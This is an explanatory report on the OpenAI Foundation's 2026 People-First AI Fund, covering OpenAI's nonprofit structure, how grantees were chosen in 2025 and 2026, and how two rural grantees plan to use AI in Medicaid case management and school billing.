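# The OpenAI Foundation's 2026 People-First AI Fund and its 163 grantees

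## What was announced, and who is giving the money

The People-First AI Fund gives grants to community nonprofits in the United States that want to explore uses of artificial intelligence. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI, funds the programme. On 1 October 2026 the Foundation named 163 organisations that will share $50 million in the Fund's second round, an average of about $307,000 each. According to the Foundation's announcement, *Supporting Communities* (2026), the recipients come from 35 states and Washington, D.C., and serve both rural and urban communities.

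The round covers three areas. The community support services group consists of organisations that help people find legal aid, housing, food, disability services and other benefits. The arts and culture group includes a jazz workshop in Nashville and the charity that supports the Los Angeles Public Library. The journalism and media group includes local newsrooms and organisations that fund newsrooms or connect them with one another. Most of the 163 grantees are new to the Fund, but a few received money in its first round, also $50 million, which the Foundation launched in September 2025.

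### The charity and the company

The grants come from the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, and not from OpenAI Group PBC, the company that makes ChatGPT. Both organisations go by the name OpenAI.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to expand its research and bring products to market, and the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to tax filings cited in WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The nonprofit gave $7.6 million in grants in 2024, and the 2026 round of the Fund alone is more than six times that amount. The recipients have also changed. The 2024 grants included $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for safety research at the University of California, Berkeley (Observer, 2026), while the 2026 grantees include legal aid offices and jazz teachers.

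OpenAI adopted its present structure on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders. The Foundation controls the company and, separately, owns part of it.

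According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. That implies the whole company was worth roughly $500 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that mark, the more shares the Foundation gets.

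In an ordinary company, the other shareholders could outvote an owner with 26%, but the Foundation controls OpenAI through special voting and governance rights that no other shareholder has. It appoints every member of the company's board and can replace any of them at any time, even if Microsoft and all the other investors object. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, describes these rights a little more narrowly. It says that only the Foundation can hire directors, but that its right to fire them is not exclusive. The campaign also says the Foundation can halt the release of an AI model on safety or security grounds.

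The Foundation's board holds these rights. The Foundation is a separate legal body with its own money, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board. At the restructuring, the Foundation's board had eight members, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. All except Zico Kolter also had a vote on the company's board. Kolter, a machine learning professor, chairs the Foundation's safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI promised to move a second director to the same position within a year. In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that two more executives, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial firm BNY, were joining both boards.

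According to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the nonprofit entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $167 billion, nearly all of it in OpenAI shares and rights to shares. How much it can give away over the long run therefore depends on how the company does. Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs both the nonprofit's and the company's boards, presents this as an advantage in *Built to benefit everyone*, since the more OpenAI succeeds as a business, the more the nonprofit can spend on philanthropy.

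### Where the Fund sits among the Foundation's programmes

In March 2026 the Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* divided the plan among life sciences, jobs and the economy, "AI resilience" (preparing society for the harms that more capable AI could bring) and community programmes. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) confirms that the Fund's 2026 round is part of that $1 billion. The round makes up about a twentieth of it. The Foundation has also committed $25 billion, with no deadline, to curing diseases and to AI resilience, but the Fund is not part of that commitment.

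The OpenAI Foundation lists three priority programmes on its website. Jacob Trefethen, who came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, heads life sciences and curing diseases. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, heads AI resilience. Anna Makanju heads civil society and philanthropy. She joined in April 2026 from OpenAI, where she had been vice president of global impact. The foundation has separately committed an initial $250 million for work on jobs and the economy, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*.

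The Fund is closest in purpose to Makanju's civil society programme, which started in August 2026. The Fund began in 2025 on the advice of a temporary commission that OpenAI had set up to guide its giving. Makanju's *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* cites the Fund as experience to build on, then sets out different priorities: putting AI to work in essential services, helping nonprofits adopt it, and building tools that many of them can share. The programme's first commitment was $100 million to the Common Health Coalition for an effort to double hepatitis C cure rates in four states. That is twice what all 163 organisations in the Fund's 2026 round will receive together, and most of the Fund's grants have no such defined goal.

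In March 2026 the Foundation began looking for an executive director to run it day to day, but it had not named one by late June, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Until someone takes the post, the programme heads work directly under the board.

### The language of the grants

Applicants to the Fund had to be public charities. A US nonprofit with tax-exempt status under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code is either a public charity or a private foundation. Public charities, such as a food bank that runs on local donations, mostly draw on many donors, government money or fees. A private foundation, such as the Gates Foundation, is typically funded by one family or company. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, despite its name and its single enormous asset.

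The Foundation uses operating budgets to limit the Fund to small and mid-sized organisations. An operating budget is what an organisation spends in a year to run itself and its programmes. A museum's operating budget, for example, includes wages, rent and exhibitions, but not the value of its paintings.

The standard award is an unrestricted grant, which the recipient may spend on any part of its charitable work. A legal aid office could spend it on an interpreter's salary, rent or a software subscription. A restricted grant would limit the office to the project named in the agreement.

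The OpenAI Foundation opened the 2026 round to some regranting organisations, which pass grant money on to other organisations. A community foundation, for instance, might divide $500,000 among twenty neighbourhood groups that are too small to deal with a national funder. The call for applications, *Committing to communities* (2026), bars regranting organisations from receiving unrestricted operating grants and sets additional conditions on how they use the money and report on it. The October announcement uses the phrase "unrestricted grants" without this exception, so the description probably does not fit all 163 recipients.

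The Foundation also calls the Fund "product-agnostic", meaning that grantees have "full autonomy to choose—or not—any tool or platform" that they think serves their work best. The call for applications used the term "platform-agnostic" and said that the use of particular AI tools or providers would not affect funding decisions. A grantee can therefore build on Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini and keep its grant. However, the call asked applicants to show a genuine interest in exploring AI, although they needed no experience with it.

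### What a language model does in a small office

Most of the uses that grantees describe rely on language models, the AI systems that produce text in products such as ChatGPT. In a six-person office, a language model can draft a letter to a landlord or a report to a donor, translate a flyer into Spanish, or summarize a forty-page rule change in one page. It can also answer questions from a set of documents through a method called retrieval, in which software finds the relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. A housing adviser who asks about notice periods then gets an answer based on the current state handbook, ideally with a link to the page, rather than on what the model learned in training.

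The typical error is a false statement in fluent, confident prose, such as a court case that never happened or a deadline that is ten days off, so the reader can't detect it from the wording. A summary can leave out the one exception that applies to the client, and a translation can turn "may" into "must". Retrieval makes invented facts less likely, but the search can miss the right page or return an old version of a rule, and the model will then write an equally fluent answer from the wrong material. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, but a caseworker who has seen fifty correct answers in a row is also less likely to check the next one.

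### Selections, plans and uses already under way

The October announcement is first-hand evidence of which organisations the Foundation selected, how much money they will share, and which areas they work in. It is weaker evidence of what the grantees do with AI, because it describes only a few of them, in a sentence or two each, and the funder wrote those descriptions when it announced the grants.

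Many of those sentences describe future work. JustFix, a New York organisation for renters, "is exploring" tools to help tenants understand rent records and deal with eviction. The Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable and to look into an AI listening companion for people new to jazz. The August Wilson African American Cultural Center in Pennsylvania plans to use AI to reduce its administrative work. The announcement shows that the organisations want to try these tools, but not that the tools already exist.

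Other grantees have started using AI. Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance, which gives free civil legal help in Kern County, California, is piloting AI tools for intake, the first interview in which an office learns what a caller needs and whether it can take the case. Honolulu Civil Beat, a newsroom in Hawaii, uses AI to make state legislative records easier to search. These reports don't establish how well the tools work.

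The Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina has gone furthest and has figures for its results. It helps rural schools claim public money for student mental health services, and it uses AI in the back-office work. The OpenAI Foundation credits it with helping partner schools double their revenue from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and triple the number of students who receive services. The 2026 grant cannot have caused these gains, which came before it. The Foundation doesn't give a starting level, and a doubling would mean much less if revenue started very low. It also doesn't separate the effect of the AI from that of the institute's other help.

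The Foundation reports that the support and arts groups share a hope that if AI takes over some of the paperwork, staff will have more time for the people they serve. The grants are unrestricted, so the groups are not required to pursue this. The Nashville Jazz Workshop, for example, could drop the listening companion and spend the money on teachers, and it would still be using the grant as intended.

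## How recipients were chosen in 2025 and 2026

In both rounds of the Fund, the Foundation published eligibility rules, accepted applications for a month and left the final choice to its board. In 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 organisations through this open call, and the board picked six more recipients for the remaining $9.5 million. In 2026 it divided $50 million among 163 organisations, under rules that were narrower on most points but made some regranting organisations eligible.

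### The Nonprofit Commission

In April 2025 OpenAI convened a Nonprofit Commission to gather advice on its philanthropy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem*, its members were Dolores Huerta, a veteran labour and civil rights activist; Monica Lozano, a former media executive; Robert Ross, the president of the California Endowment; and Jack Oliver, a political and financial adviser. Daniel Zingale, who had advised three California governors, coordinated their work. Newsday reported that the members avoided all contact with Sam Altman to protect their independence, but spoke with senior engineers at the company.

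The Commission toured California, collected comments online and heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations in three months. Much of its July 2025 report is about broad principles, but several recommendations resemble the later Fund. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) urged the nonprofit to hold open calls and to set up a fast emergency fund for community groups while other funders were withdrawing. It also recommended funding local museums, community music and theatre, and working through community foundations, which already know the small groups in their area. One of its examples was a tool that helps tenants foresee an eviction and find legal aid, similar to what JustFix is now exploring.

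The Commission also asked for long-term funding, clear selection criteria, and public dashboards that track where grants go and what they achieve. Its recommendations weren't binding on OpenAI. In a statement that OpenAI (2025) published on 17 July, the board thanked the members and promised to keep listening but didn't commit to any particular recommendation. The same month, OpenAI pledged $50 million to nonprofits, and in September it launched the People-First AI Fund to distribute the money.

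### The 2025 open call

Applications for the 2025 round opened on 8 September and closed on 8 October. Its subject areas differed from those of the 2026 round. According to OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025), the money was for AI literacy, "community innovation" and economic opportunity. A literacy project might train teachers or faith leaders to explain AI to their communities. Community innovation meant residents helping to decide how a school, library or clinic uses AI, and economic opportunity included job training and worker cooperatives. Applicants did not need to be using AI already.

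Only US public charities with operating budgets below $10 million could apply, and OpenAI said it would "primarily" consider those above $500,000. It ruled out regranting and fiscally sponsored projects, which lack their own tax-exempt status and operate under a charity that receives donations for them. Two days after applications opened, OpenAI responded to many questions by adding that programmes, centres and departments of larger institutions were also ineligible, even if they had separate budgets under $10 million.

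The application form had four short questions. A team in southern Virginia applying on behalf of the SOVA Innovation Hub, which offers shared workspace and digital training, filled it in "with a little help from Chat GPT", according to Cardinal News' *Southside organization receives grant from the Open AI Foundation* (2025). One person involved called the process the "fastest grant thing I've ever seen in my life".

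OpenAI counted nearly 3,000 applicants. *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025), an Associated Press article published by the Chronicle of Philanthropy, puts the number slightly above 3,000. Adam Hertzman, a consultant who helped a Pittsburgh youth orchestra apply, told the AP he would have expected more applicants, given the size of the grants and how simple the form was. He thought few small and mid-sized nonprofits had heard of the call for applications.

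### Review and selection in 2025

Zingale stayed on to help the Foundation turn the Commission's advice into a working programme. His team then reviewed the applications in several stages, together with outside grantmaking experts, advisers and members of the Commission. In its December 2025 announcement, OpenAI stressed that people reviewed every application. The reviewers sent a shortlist to the Foundation's board, which made the final decisions. The process took eight weeks, an average of about 375 applications a week. OpenAI did not name the outside experts or explain how they ranked the applicants.

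Commission members took part in the review, which raises a question about conflicts of interest. The Dolores Huerta Foundation, which Huerta founded, is among the 208 grantees. So are PICO California, Radio Bilingüe, Hispanas Organized for Political Equality and the California Association of African American Superintendents and Administrators, all of which are quoted in the Commission's report. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether Huerta took part in the review, or whether reviewers stepped aside when they knew an applicant. Some overlap was likely in any case, because the Commission had sought out trusted community groups in California and the Fund then looked for the same kind of group. A published rule on conflicts would have made it easier to tell whether the connections helped.

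On 3 December 2025 the Foundation named the 208 recipients. Few specialise in technology, and many had never used AI or had only started to explore it. They include a public library in Ephrata, Pennsylvania, a health centre serving remote parts of Alaska, and Maui Roots Reborn, which gives legal and financial help to immigrants in Hawaii.

OpenAI acknowledged that Californian nonprofits made up a sizeable share of recipients and linked this to its commitment to its home state. In the published list, California is the only state given for 71 of the 208 grantees (34%) and appears alongside other states for another 24. California has about 12% of the US population. The list doesn't include grant sizes, so it doesn't show whether the state received a similar share of the money.

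A few grantees have disclosed how much they received. The Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras, the Pittsburgh group that Hertzman helped, received $90,000, equal to 10% of its annual budget. It had proposed exploring two apps, one of which would record rehearsals and let players find the conductor's comments next to the matching passage of music. In Minnesota, MPR News' *Twin Cities nonprofits land funding from OpenAI's new philanthropic arm* (2025) reported awards of up to $450,000 to local grantees.

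### The six board-directed grants

OpenAI had held back $9.5 million of the first $50 million for board-directed grants, whose recipients the OpenAI Foundation's board picks without an open call. It wanted these to go to organisations already doing ambitious work with AI, in health and other fields. The Foundation named six recipients shortly before the 2026 round opened, and five of them work in health.

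CareMessage sends low-income patients health information and appointment support by text message. It has reached 22 million people and is adding AI to its platform. Dollar For helps patients apply to have hospital bills forgiven. It has cleared more than $150 million of medical debt for over 47,000 patients and hopes AI will help it reach $1 billion. OCHIN, which supports digital tools at more than 2,200 care sites in 42 states, is starting a programme to help rural and community clinics adopt AI.

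The work of Every Cure and the Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research is closer to medical science. Every Cure looks for new uses for approved drugs. Its software scores about 3,000 drugs against some 18,500 diseases, or roughly 55 million pairs, so that researchers can start with the most promising ones. The grant is meant to help it double the number of promising pairs it can evaluate. The Manton Center, at Boston Children's Hospital, is building an AI assistant to help clinicians re-examine the genetic data of patients with undiagnosed rare diseases. The sixth recipient, the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, will train local reporters to use AI.

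The Foundation did not publish the individual amounts. The average was about $1.6 million ($9.5 million divided by six), eight times the average in the open call. The recipients were also a different sort of organisation. They had national reach, and several already had AI systems in use. The Manton Center was ineligible for the open call because it is part of a hospital.

### Who could apply in 2026

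Applications for the second round ran from 15 June to 15 July 2026. The Foundation replaced the 2025 subject areas with community support services, arts and culture, and journalism and media. Among support services, it gave priority to organisations that help people with legal problems, public benefits or disability access. The new areas gave museums, libraries and newsrooms categories of their own, but made it harder for some 2025 grantees to fit. Digital NEST, which prepares young people in California farming towns for technology jobs, would have had to present itself as a support service.

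The eligibility rules, in the OpenAI Foundation's call for applications, work as a series of filters.

Recipients had to be public charities, which excluded local newspapers run for profit and neighbourhood groups that had never registered as charities. The Los Angeles Public Library is a city department, but the separate charity that raises money for it qualified and won a grant.

**Location.** The organisation had to be in one of the 50 states or Washington, D.C., and do most of its work there. This excluded charities in Puerto Rico, Guam and the other US territories, as well as American charities that worked mainly abroad. An organisation with a small project overseas could still apply.

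**Budget.** Applicants needed an operating budget between $500,000 and $10 million, and the lower limit was now firm. Almeida (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Foundation's $50M People-First AI Fund*, on the blog of a company that sells grant-writing software, that a social services agency spending $12 million was too large even if it already had a promising AI pilot. The Foundation expected to favour budgets of $1 million to $8 million, depending on demand, so a food pantry with a budget of $600,000 was eligible but started at a disadvantage.

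**Independence.** The Foundation again did not accept applications from parts of larger institutions or from fiscally sponsored programmes. For example, a university's legal clinic or a newsroom inside a journalism school could not apply. Almeida expected the ban on fiscal sponsorship to affect local news most, because many recently founded newsrooms still operate under a sponsor. Local chapters of national organisations could apply if they had their own charity status. Several received grants in 2025, including Big Brothers Big Sisters of Idaho and YWCA Greater Pittsburgh.

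**Regranting organisations.** The biggest change was that some regranting organisations could now apply. Their operating budgets had to be under $15 million, not counting the money they pass on to others. A community foundation that spends $4 million on staff and offices and gives away $60 million would be under the limit. The Foundation included these organisations because they can reach grassroots groups that have trouble getting money from large funders. The museum with a $200,000 budget might therefore still receive money, but from a local foundation and on that foundation's terms.

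These organisations do not receive unrestricted operating grants. They can fund only work in the Fund's three areas and cannot give the money to individuals. They also had to show that they know how to choose and monitor projects. The Foundation has not described in detail its reporting rules and background checks for them.

Organisations that had won grants in 2025 could apply again, although the Foundation warned them that it would mainly fund new recipients. The Rural Opportunity Institute is one of the few that received grants in both years.

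### The application form

The 2026 form had five required questions, with a combined limit of 1,450 words. Applicants described their organisation, the most urgent challenge or opportunity in their community, their results over the past year and how they earn people's trust. Only the last question was about AI, and in it applicants explained how they were using or thinking about AI and what they wanted to learn or try in the next 12 months. Past grantees also had to explain what they had achieved with the earlier money, and regranting organisations had to describe whom they fund and how they choose them.

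Applicants uploaded two years of financial statements and a current, board-approved budget. Those without audited accounts could send their latest tax return and an internal statement of income and spending. Each organisation could apply only once.

The Foundation said that strong applicants would show an interest in AI and deep trust in their communities, but it did not say how much each would count. Four of the five questions were about the organisation itself, so a good record of local work probably mattered more than a clever plan for AI. The Foundation also didn't say in the call who would read the applications, although OpenAI had said who the readers were after the 2025 round. It offered no feedback to applicants it turned down.

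### Grant size and conditions

The FAQ for applicants confirms the 10% figure, with some room for exceptions. The Fund "anticipates making grants up to 10%" of an organisation's budget, and the Foundation's board decides the final amounts. The FAQ contains a few uncorrected drafting errors, such as a deadline of 15 June, the day applications opened. But the 10% figure also appears in two June 2026 listings, Ogar's (2026) *OpenAI Foundation People-First AI Fund 2026* and one by Kindora (2026), a company that matches nonprofits with funders.

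Under the 10% guideline, the maximum grant for an ordinary applicant would be $50,000 at the bottom of the budget range and $1 million at the top. For applicants in the preferred range of $1 million to $8 million, it would be $100,000 to $800,000. Community Connections received $494,000, which implies a budget of at least $4.94 million if the board kept to the guideline. A regranting organisation just under its $15 million limit could receive up to about $1.5 million, since the Foundation asked these applicants to base their requests on their own running costs.

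A grant of 10% of an organisation's annual budget pays for about five weeks of its normal spending. In many small offices, that is enough to employ someone for a year or two, but the organisation then has to find the salary elsewhere. The grants are one-time awards, and the Foundation told applicants not to expect continued support. This is one of the clearest departures from the Commission's advice, which favoured long-term funding. However, the FAQ sets no deadline for spending the money, so grantees can spread it over several years.

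The reporting duties are light. Grantees "may be asked" to take part in check-ins or send brief updates. Almeida told readers that there would be no regular reporting beyond the usual tax paperwork, but the FAQ doesn't rule out more. The Foundation said it would send selected organisations further details. It also told applicants that it could not provide free accounts or credits, so grantees have to buy any paid AI products they want to use.

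The published rules neither require grantees to publicise the grant nor forbid them from criticising the Foundation or OpenAI. The agreement that grantees sign could include terms that are not in the call or the FAQ, but it does not appear to be public, and there is no other public evidence of whether it does.

### The two rounds compared

The second round had fewer applicants, fewer winners and larger grants.

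| | 2025 open call | 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | nearly 3,000 | nearly 1,700 |
| Grantees | 208 | 163 |
| Success rate | 208 ÷ 3,000 = about 7% | 163 ÷ 1,700 = about 10% |
| Total awarded | $40.5 million | $50 million |
| Average grant | $40.5 million ÷ 208 = about $195,000 | $50 million ÷ 163 = about $307,000 |

The 2026 applicant number is the least reliable figure in the table because it comes from a grantee's statement, not from the Foundation. The 10% success rate depends on that number. If it is right, applications fell by more than 40%. The narrower subject areas, the firm minimum budget and the warning to past grantees may each explain part of the fall.

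The odds turned out much better than Almeida had predicted. He estimated that at least 8,000 to 10,000 organisations were eligible and that between 1% and 2.5% of applicants would succeed. He assumed that nearly every eligible organisation would apply, but going by the grantee's figure, at most about a fifth did.

The average grant rose by 57%, but this probably overstates the change for an ordinary applicant because the 2025 figure leaves out the six board-directed grants. With those included, the Foundation gave $50 million to 214 organisations in 2025, an average of about $234,000, and the increase is 31%.

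The 2026 average also includes grants to regranting organisations, which were not eligible in 2025 and can receive larger sums. The OpenAI Foundation says some of its journalism grants are meant to reach a wider set of news outlets through organisations such as the American Journalism Project. A few large awards of this kind would noticeably raise the average. If ten regranting organisations had received $1 million each, for instance, the other 153 grantees would have averaged about $261,000.

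## Medicaid paperwork: Community Connections and Rural Opportunity Institute

Medicaid insures many disabled people and others on low incomes. The federal government and the states share its cost, and each state runs its own version under federal rules, so anyone who works with Medicaid answers to both the state and federal governments. Two of the Fund's 2026 grantees work with Medicaid in rural areas. Community Connections arranges long-term care for disabled and older people in southwest Colorado. The Rural Opportunity Institute teaches schools in North Carolina how to claim Medicaid money for student mental health care.

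### What a case management agency does

Community Connections, based in Durango, became the region's case management agency for disabled people in November 2023. In July 2024 it moved its direct services for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities to a new nonprofit, according to The Durango Herald's *Community Connections looks to the future*. Its case managers now help people get care from other providers. Tara Kiene, the chief executive, compares them to travel agents because they ask what the client wants, work within a budget, make the arrangements and stay reachable if something goes wrong (Kiene, in *Celebrate Case Management Appreciation Week*).

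A woman who can no longer wash or dress without help after a stroke has to qualify for Medicaid's long-term care in two ways. County staff check her finances, and the case management agency assesses how she copes from day to day, as Garfield County's *Case Management Agency* explains for another part of Colorado. If she passes both tests, her case manager helps her set goals and draws up a plan, perhaps with an aide every morning and a weekly ride to the shops. The case manager also works out what Medicaid will pay for and helps her find providers. After that, the case manager writes case notes, makes changes when an aide quits, and reports to the state. Federal rules require a new assessment and a review of the plan at least once a year.

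Community Connections' 2024 job advert, *CMA Case Manager*, set the maximum caseload at 65 clients. The post was for 40 hours a week, 10 of them for intake and referrals. At a full caseload, the remaining 30 hours allow about 28 minutes a week for each client, including paperwork.

### The same client in several systems

Colorado's case managers record assessments and other work in a state database called the Care and Case Management system (CCM). They use another system, the Bridge, to request authorisation for the services in a client's plan. CCM also has to exchange data with interChange, which handles Medicaid claims. If the connections between these systems fail, someone has to retype information that a case manager has already entered or trace the missing data.

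State notices from CCM's early months show how this happens. In July 2023 the Colorado Department of Health Care Policy and Financing (2023) warned case managers not to use a certain screen for clients who were simply assigned to another agency, because it would create a second record for the same person. CCM couldn't merge the two records, and staff might later have to re-enter the client's information. In August the department told case managers that assessments on duplicate records without a Medicaid ID were not reaching interChange. Removing duplicates then cut the link to some long-standing clients' records, so in March 2024 some case managers couldn't see those clients in the Bridge. The department explained the fault when it announced a fix (Colorado Department of Health Care Policy and Financing, 2024).

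The state may have fixed many other problems since then, but in October 2026 Kiene still said staff spent "an enormous amount of time navigating disconnected systems, duplicating documentation" and managing other administrative work.

### What Community Connections plans to do with $494,000

The Pagosa Springs Sun published the agency's statement about its plans as *Community Connections awarded $494,000 OpenAI Foundation grant to pioneer AI innovation* (2026). The agency's partner is the Center for Rural AI, a Durango nonprofit initiative that helps rural communities develop and adopt AI. Andrew Aitken, who founded and runs the Center, hopes to create tools that other rural agencies can adapt. The statement describes possibilities to explore rather than finished designs.

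The most ambitious idea is to connect the administrative systems, which would directly reduce the repeated typing. But the state controls CCM, the Bridge and interChange, so Community Connections would probably need the state's cooperation to connect software to them. Otherwise it could try a tool that copies information from one screen to another, which would be easier to start but could break whenever the state redesigned a page.

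The agency has more control over automating routine steps. Software could remind a case manager that an annual review is due, or fill in part of a form from notes already in the file. The agency also wants an internal assistant to give staff consistent answers. Retrieval suits this task, since the answers are in state rules and manuals. But if the assistant relies on an outdated rule, every case manager who asks about it will get the same wrong answer, and the mistake could spread through many files before anyone notices.

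Community Connections might later build a portal for clients that could turn speech into text, translate documents and offer simplified versions for people with intellectual disabilities or limited literacy. It plans to design the portal with clients' input, which should help it learn whether they understand the simplified text. Accuracy will be harder to check because clients who need the simplified version often can't compare it with the original, so someone else will have to make that comparison.

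Community Connections serves more than 1,500 people a year in five counties, so the one-time grant comes to about $330 per person. The Fund's $10 million limit on applicants' budgets and its 10% guideline for grants suggest that the award is between 5% and 10% of the agency's annual spending. Not everyone the agency serves would benefit from better case management software, since it also runs a programme for infants and toddlers with developmental delays and gives families money for equipment and other needs.

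The time saved may be modest. If all 1,500 people had case managers with full caseloads of 65, there would be about 23 case managers. If AI saved each of them two hours a week for 50 weeks, the agency would gain 2,300 hours a year, slightly more than one full-time job. At that rate, $494,000 works out at about $215 per hour saved over one year, or $43 over five years before the cost of maintaining the software. The grant would look like much better value if other agencies also used the tools, as Kiene and Aitken hope. An agency in another state could copy the design of the staff assistant and load its own manuals, but it would have little use for software built around the Bridge.

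### How schools bill Medicaid

Under school Medicaid, a district pays its own staff first, and Medicaid then reimburses part of the cost. EdNC's *From pilot program to statewide model* reports that Meagan Crews, the director of mental health for Jackson County's schools in North Carolina, had assumed it worked like private practice, where a therapist bills an insurer for each session.

To work out that part, the state uses the Random Moment Time Study. A statewide sample of school health staff report what they are doing at randomly chosen moments, and the state uses their answers to estimate how much of their time they spend on health services and related administration. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a district spends $400,000 on its health staff. If the study estimates that they spend 30% of their time on covered care, $120,000 counts. If half the students are on Medicaid,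 that falls to $60,000, and if the federal government pays 65% of the cost, the district gets $39,000. If a counsellor doesn't answer because she is busy with a student, that work is missing from the data.

Schools have long billed Medicaid for students in special education. A federal policy change in 2014 let them bill for covered services to any student on Medicaid, and North Carolina expanded its own programme in 2019. The state still required a written plan of a recognised type, such as a behaviour plan or a "504 plan", which sets out support for a disabled student in ordinary classes. It has been seeking to accept other written care plans, so that a school could bill for a social worker's diagnosis and treatment of a student's anxiety. A school also needs a parent's written consent before billing, according to the North Carolina Department of Public Instruction's *NC Medicaid School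 Based Services*.

Small rural districts often have nobody with the time to learn the rules on consent, records and who is qualified to provide care, so they may leave money unclaimed. Fear of making mistakes may also deter them from filing claims. Sarah Broome, the Medicaid expert who coaches the North Carolina schools, told EdNC that there is "a lot of fear and anxiety about doing it wrong".

### The Rural Opportunity Institute's results

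The institute's programme grew out of a pilot at a school in Edgecombe County for students expelled from ordinary high schools. In 2022 its coordinator, Quarry Williams, looked to Medicaid to fund counselling that would not stop when a grant ran out. In one semester the school gave 21 students 120 counselling sessions, and suspensions across the programme fell by 28% from the semester before. The fall is encouraging, but the school was small and there was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of it was due to counselling.

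The institute then worked with state agencies on a guide to school billing, which Broome wrote. It was about 100 pages long, and many districts found it overwhelming. So in 2024 the institute started the Medicaid Learning Collaborative, which combined monthly online sessions with individual coaching from Broome. The Rural Opportunity Institute's *Medicaid Learning Collaborative* (2025) reports the programme's first-year results. Nine districts and charter schools took part in the 2024–25 school year. The five in the area served by the programme's funder got more intensive help than the other four.

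Three times as many students received mental health support in the five districts as in 2023–24. This is almost certainly the tripling that the OpenAI Foundation cites, but it applies only to these districts, not to all the institute's partners. The median number of students supported per district was 129, compared with 42 in the four districts with lighter support. If the median also tripled, it started at about 43 in the five districts. Their response rate to the time study rose from 50% to 89%.

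The numbers are consistent with a useful programme, but they can't isolate its effect. The institute chose the five districts by location, which is better than choosing the keenest, but they may still have differed from other districts in size or number of counsellors. North Carolina was also working to make school billing easier at the time. AMCHP's *NC School Medicaid Toolkit* (2026), an entry in a database run by a national association for maternal and child health programmes, lists Corona Insights as the outside evaluator. According to the entry, most of the evidence comes from the districts' own reports, and nobody has run a randomised evaluation. The figures for students' well-being are even weaker evidence, because they record what school staff perceived. The institute reports that 75% of the five districts saw a "major" impact, but that isn't a whole number of districts, so at least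 one may not have answered.

The Foundation's other claim, that partner schools doubled their Medicaid revenue, is harder to trace. AMCHP reports that reimbursement rose but gives no amount, and the institute's summary of the first year has no revenue figure. Person County took part in the first year and learned how the system works, but it was not yet billing Medicaid for mental health services when EdNC spoke to its staff. A district like that can help more students without earning more from Medicaid.

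AI's share of the work is unknown. The Foundation mentions AI only for back-office work, which suggests that the institute's staff used it, not the schools. AMCHP and EdNC describe the programme in detail, including its coaching, templates and exchange of advice between districts, but don't mention AI. Crews told EdNC that after joining, her team removed unnecessary steps from its process for referring students, and the number who got help rose significantly. Removing those steps didn't require software. AI may well have helped a small nonprofit support nine districts at once, but coaching more likely caused most of the gains.

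The institute's first grant from the Fund, in December 2025, also came too late to have caused the tripling. The collaborative grew to 19 districts and charter schools in its second year, and the institute told EdNC that it had no funding to continue after that. The new grant could pay for more coaching.

### Other AI projects in benefits work

Community Connections believes its project could be among the first of its kind for Medicaid case management agencies. Governments are already trying similar tools in other benefits offices. The Public Benefit Innovation Fund, run by the Center for Civic Futures, awarded $11 million to 11 AI projects meant to make benefits easier to get, Teale reported in *Nonprofit pledges $11M to help states modernize benefits programs*. Maryland agencies won more than $2.6 million from the fund over two years, according to Eckerle in *Maryland wins $2.6 million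 in AI grants*. One Maryland project will help staff with complex rules and documents, similar to the assistant planned in Durango. The other will streamline checks on whether people meet work requirements for Medicaid and food assistance.

Some services already deal with the public. ThriveLink uses AI to enrol people by telephone in health insurance, food stamps and help with utility bills, and has partners in rural California, according to the Center for Health Care Strategies' *Using Tech Enabled Solutions to Improve Care Quality and Access*. These projects show that agencies want the tools, but not that the tools work. For Community Connections, good evidence would include the time staff spend on each case before and after they start using AI, and the share of a random sample of AI-assisted forms that an experienced case manager has to correct.

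Speed alone would be a poor measure, because a quick but wrong answer about eligibility can leave someone without care. A tool that covers only the rules on daily functioning might show that the woman with the stroke qualifies before the county has checked her income. It would be worse if a portal wrongly showed that she doesn't qualify, because she might never apply, and no case manager would see the mistake. An assistant that only staff can use is safer to start with, as long as they check its answers against the rule.

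Billing errors can be expensive even without AI. Before Colorado reorganised its case management, state auditors reviewed the 20 nonprofits that then managed services for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. They found nearly $1 million in payments for claims that broke the rules or for services that nobody had provided, and some case managers who were not checking on clients regularly, according to Rocky Mountain PBS's *State audit finds more problems with system to help vulnerable adults*. Software could catch some of this by flagging claims with no matching visit, but a language model that drafts notes from a template could also write a convincing record of a visit that never took place. In the schools' time study, too, employees must report what they were actually doing, even if a suggested answer looks plausible.

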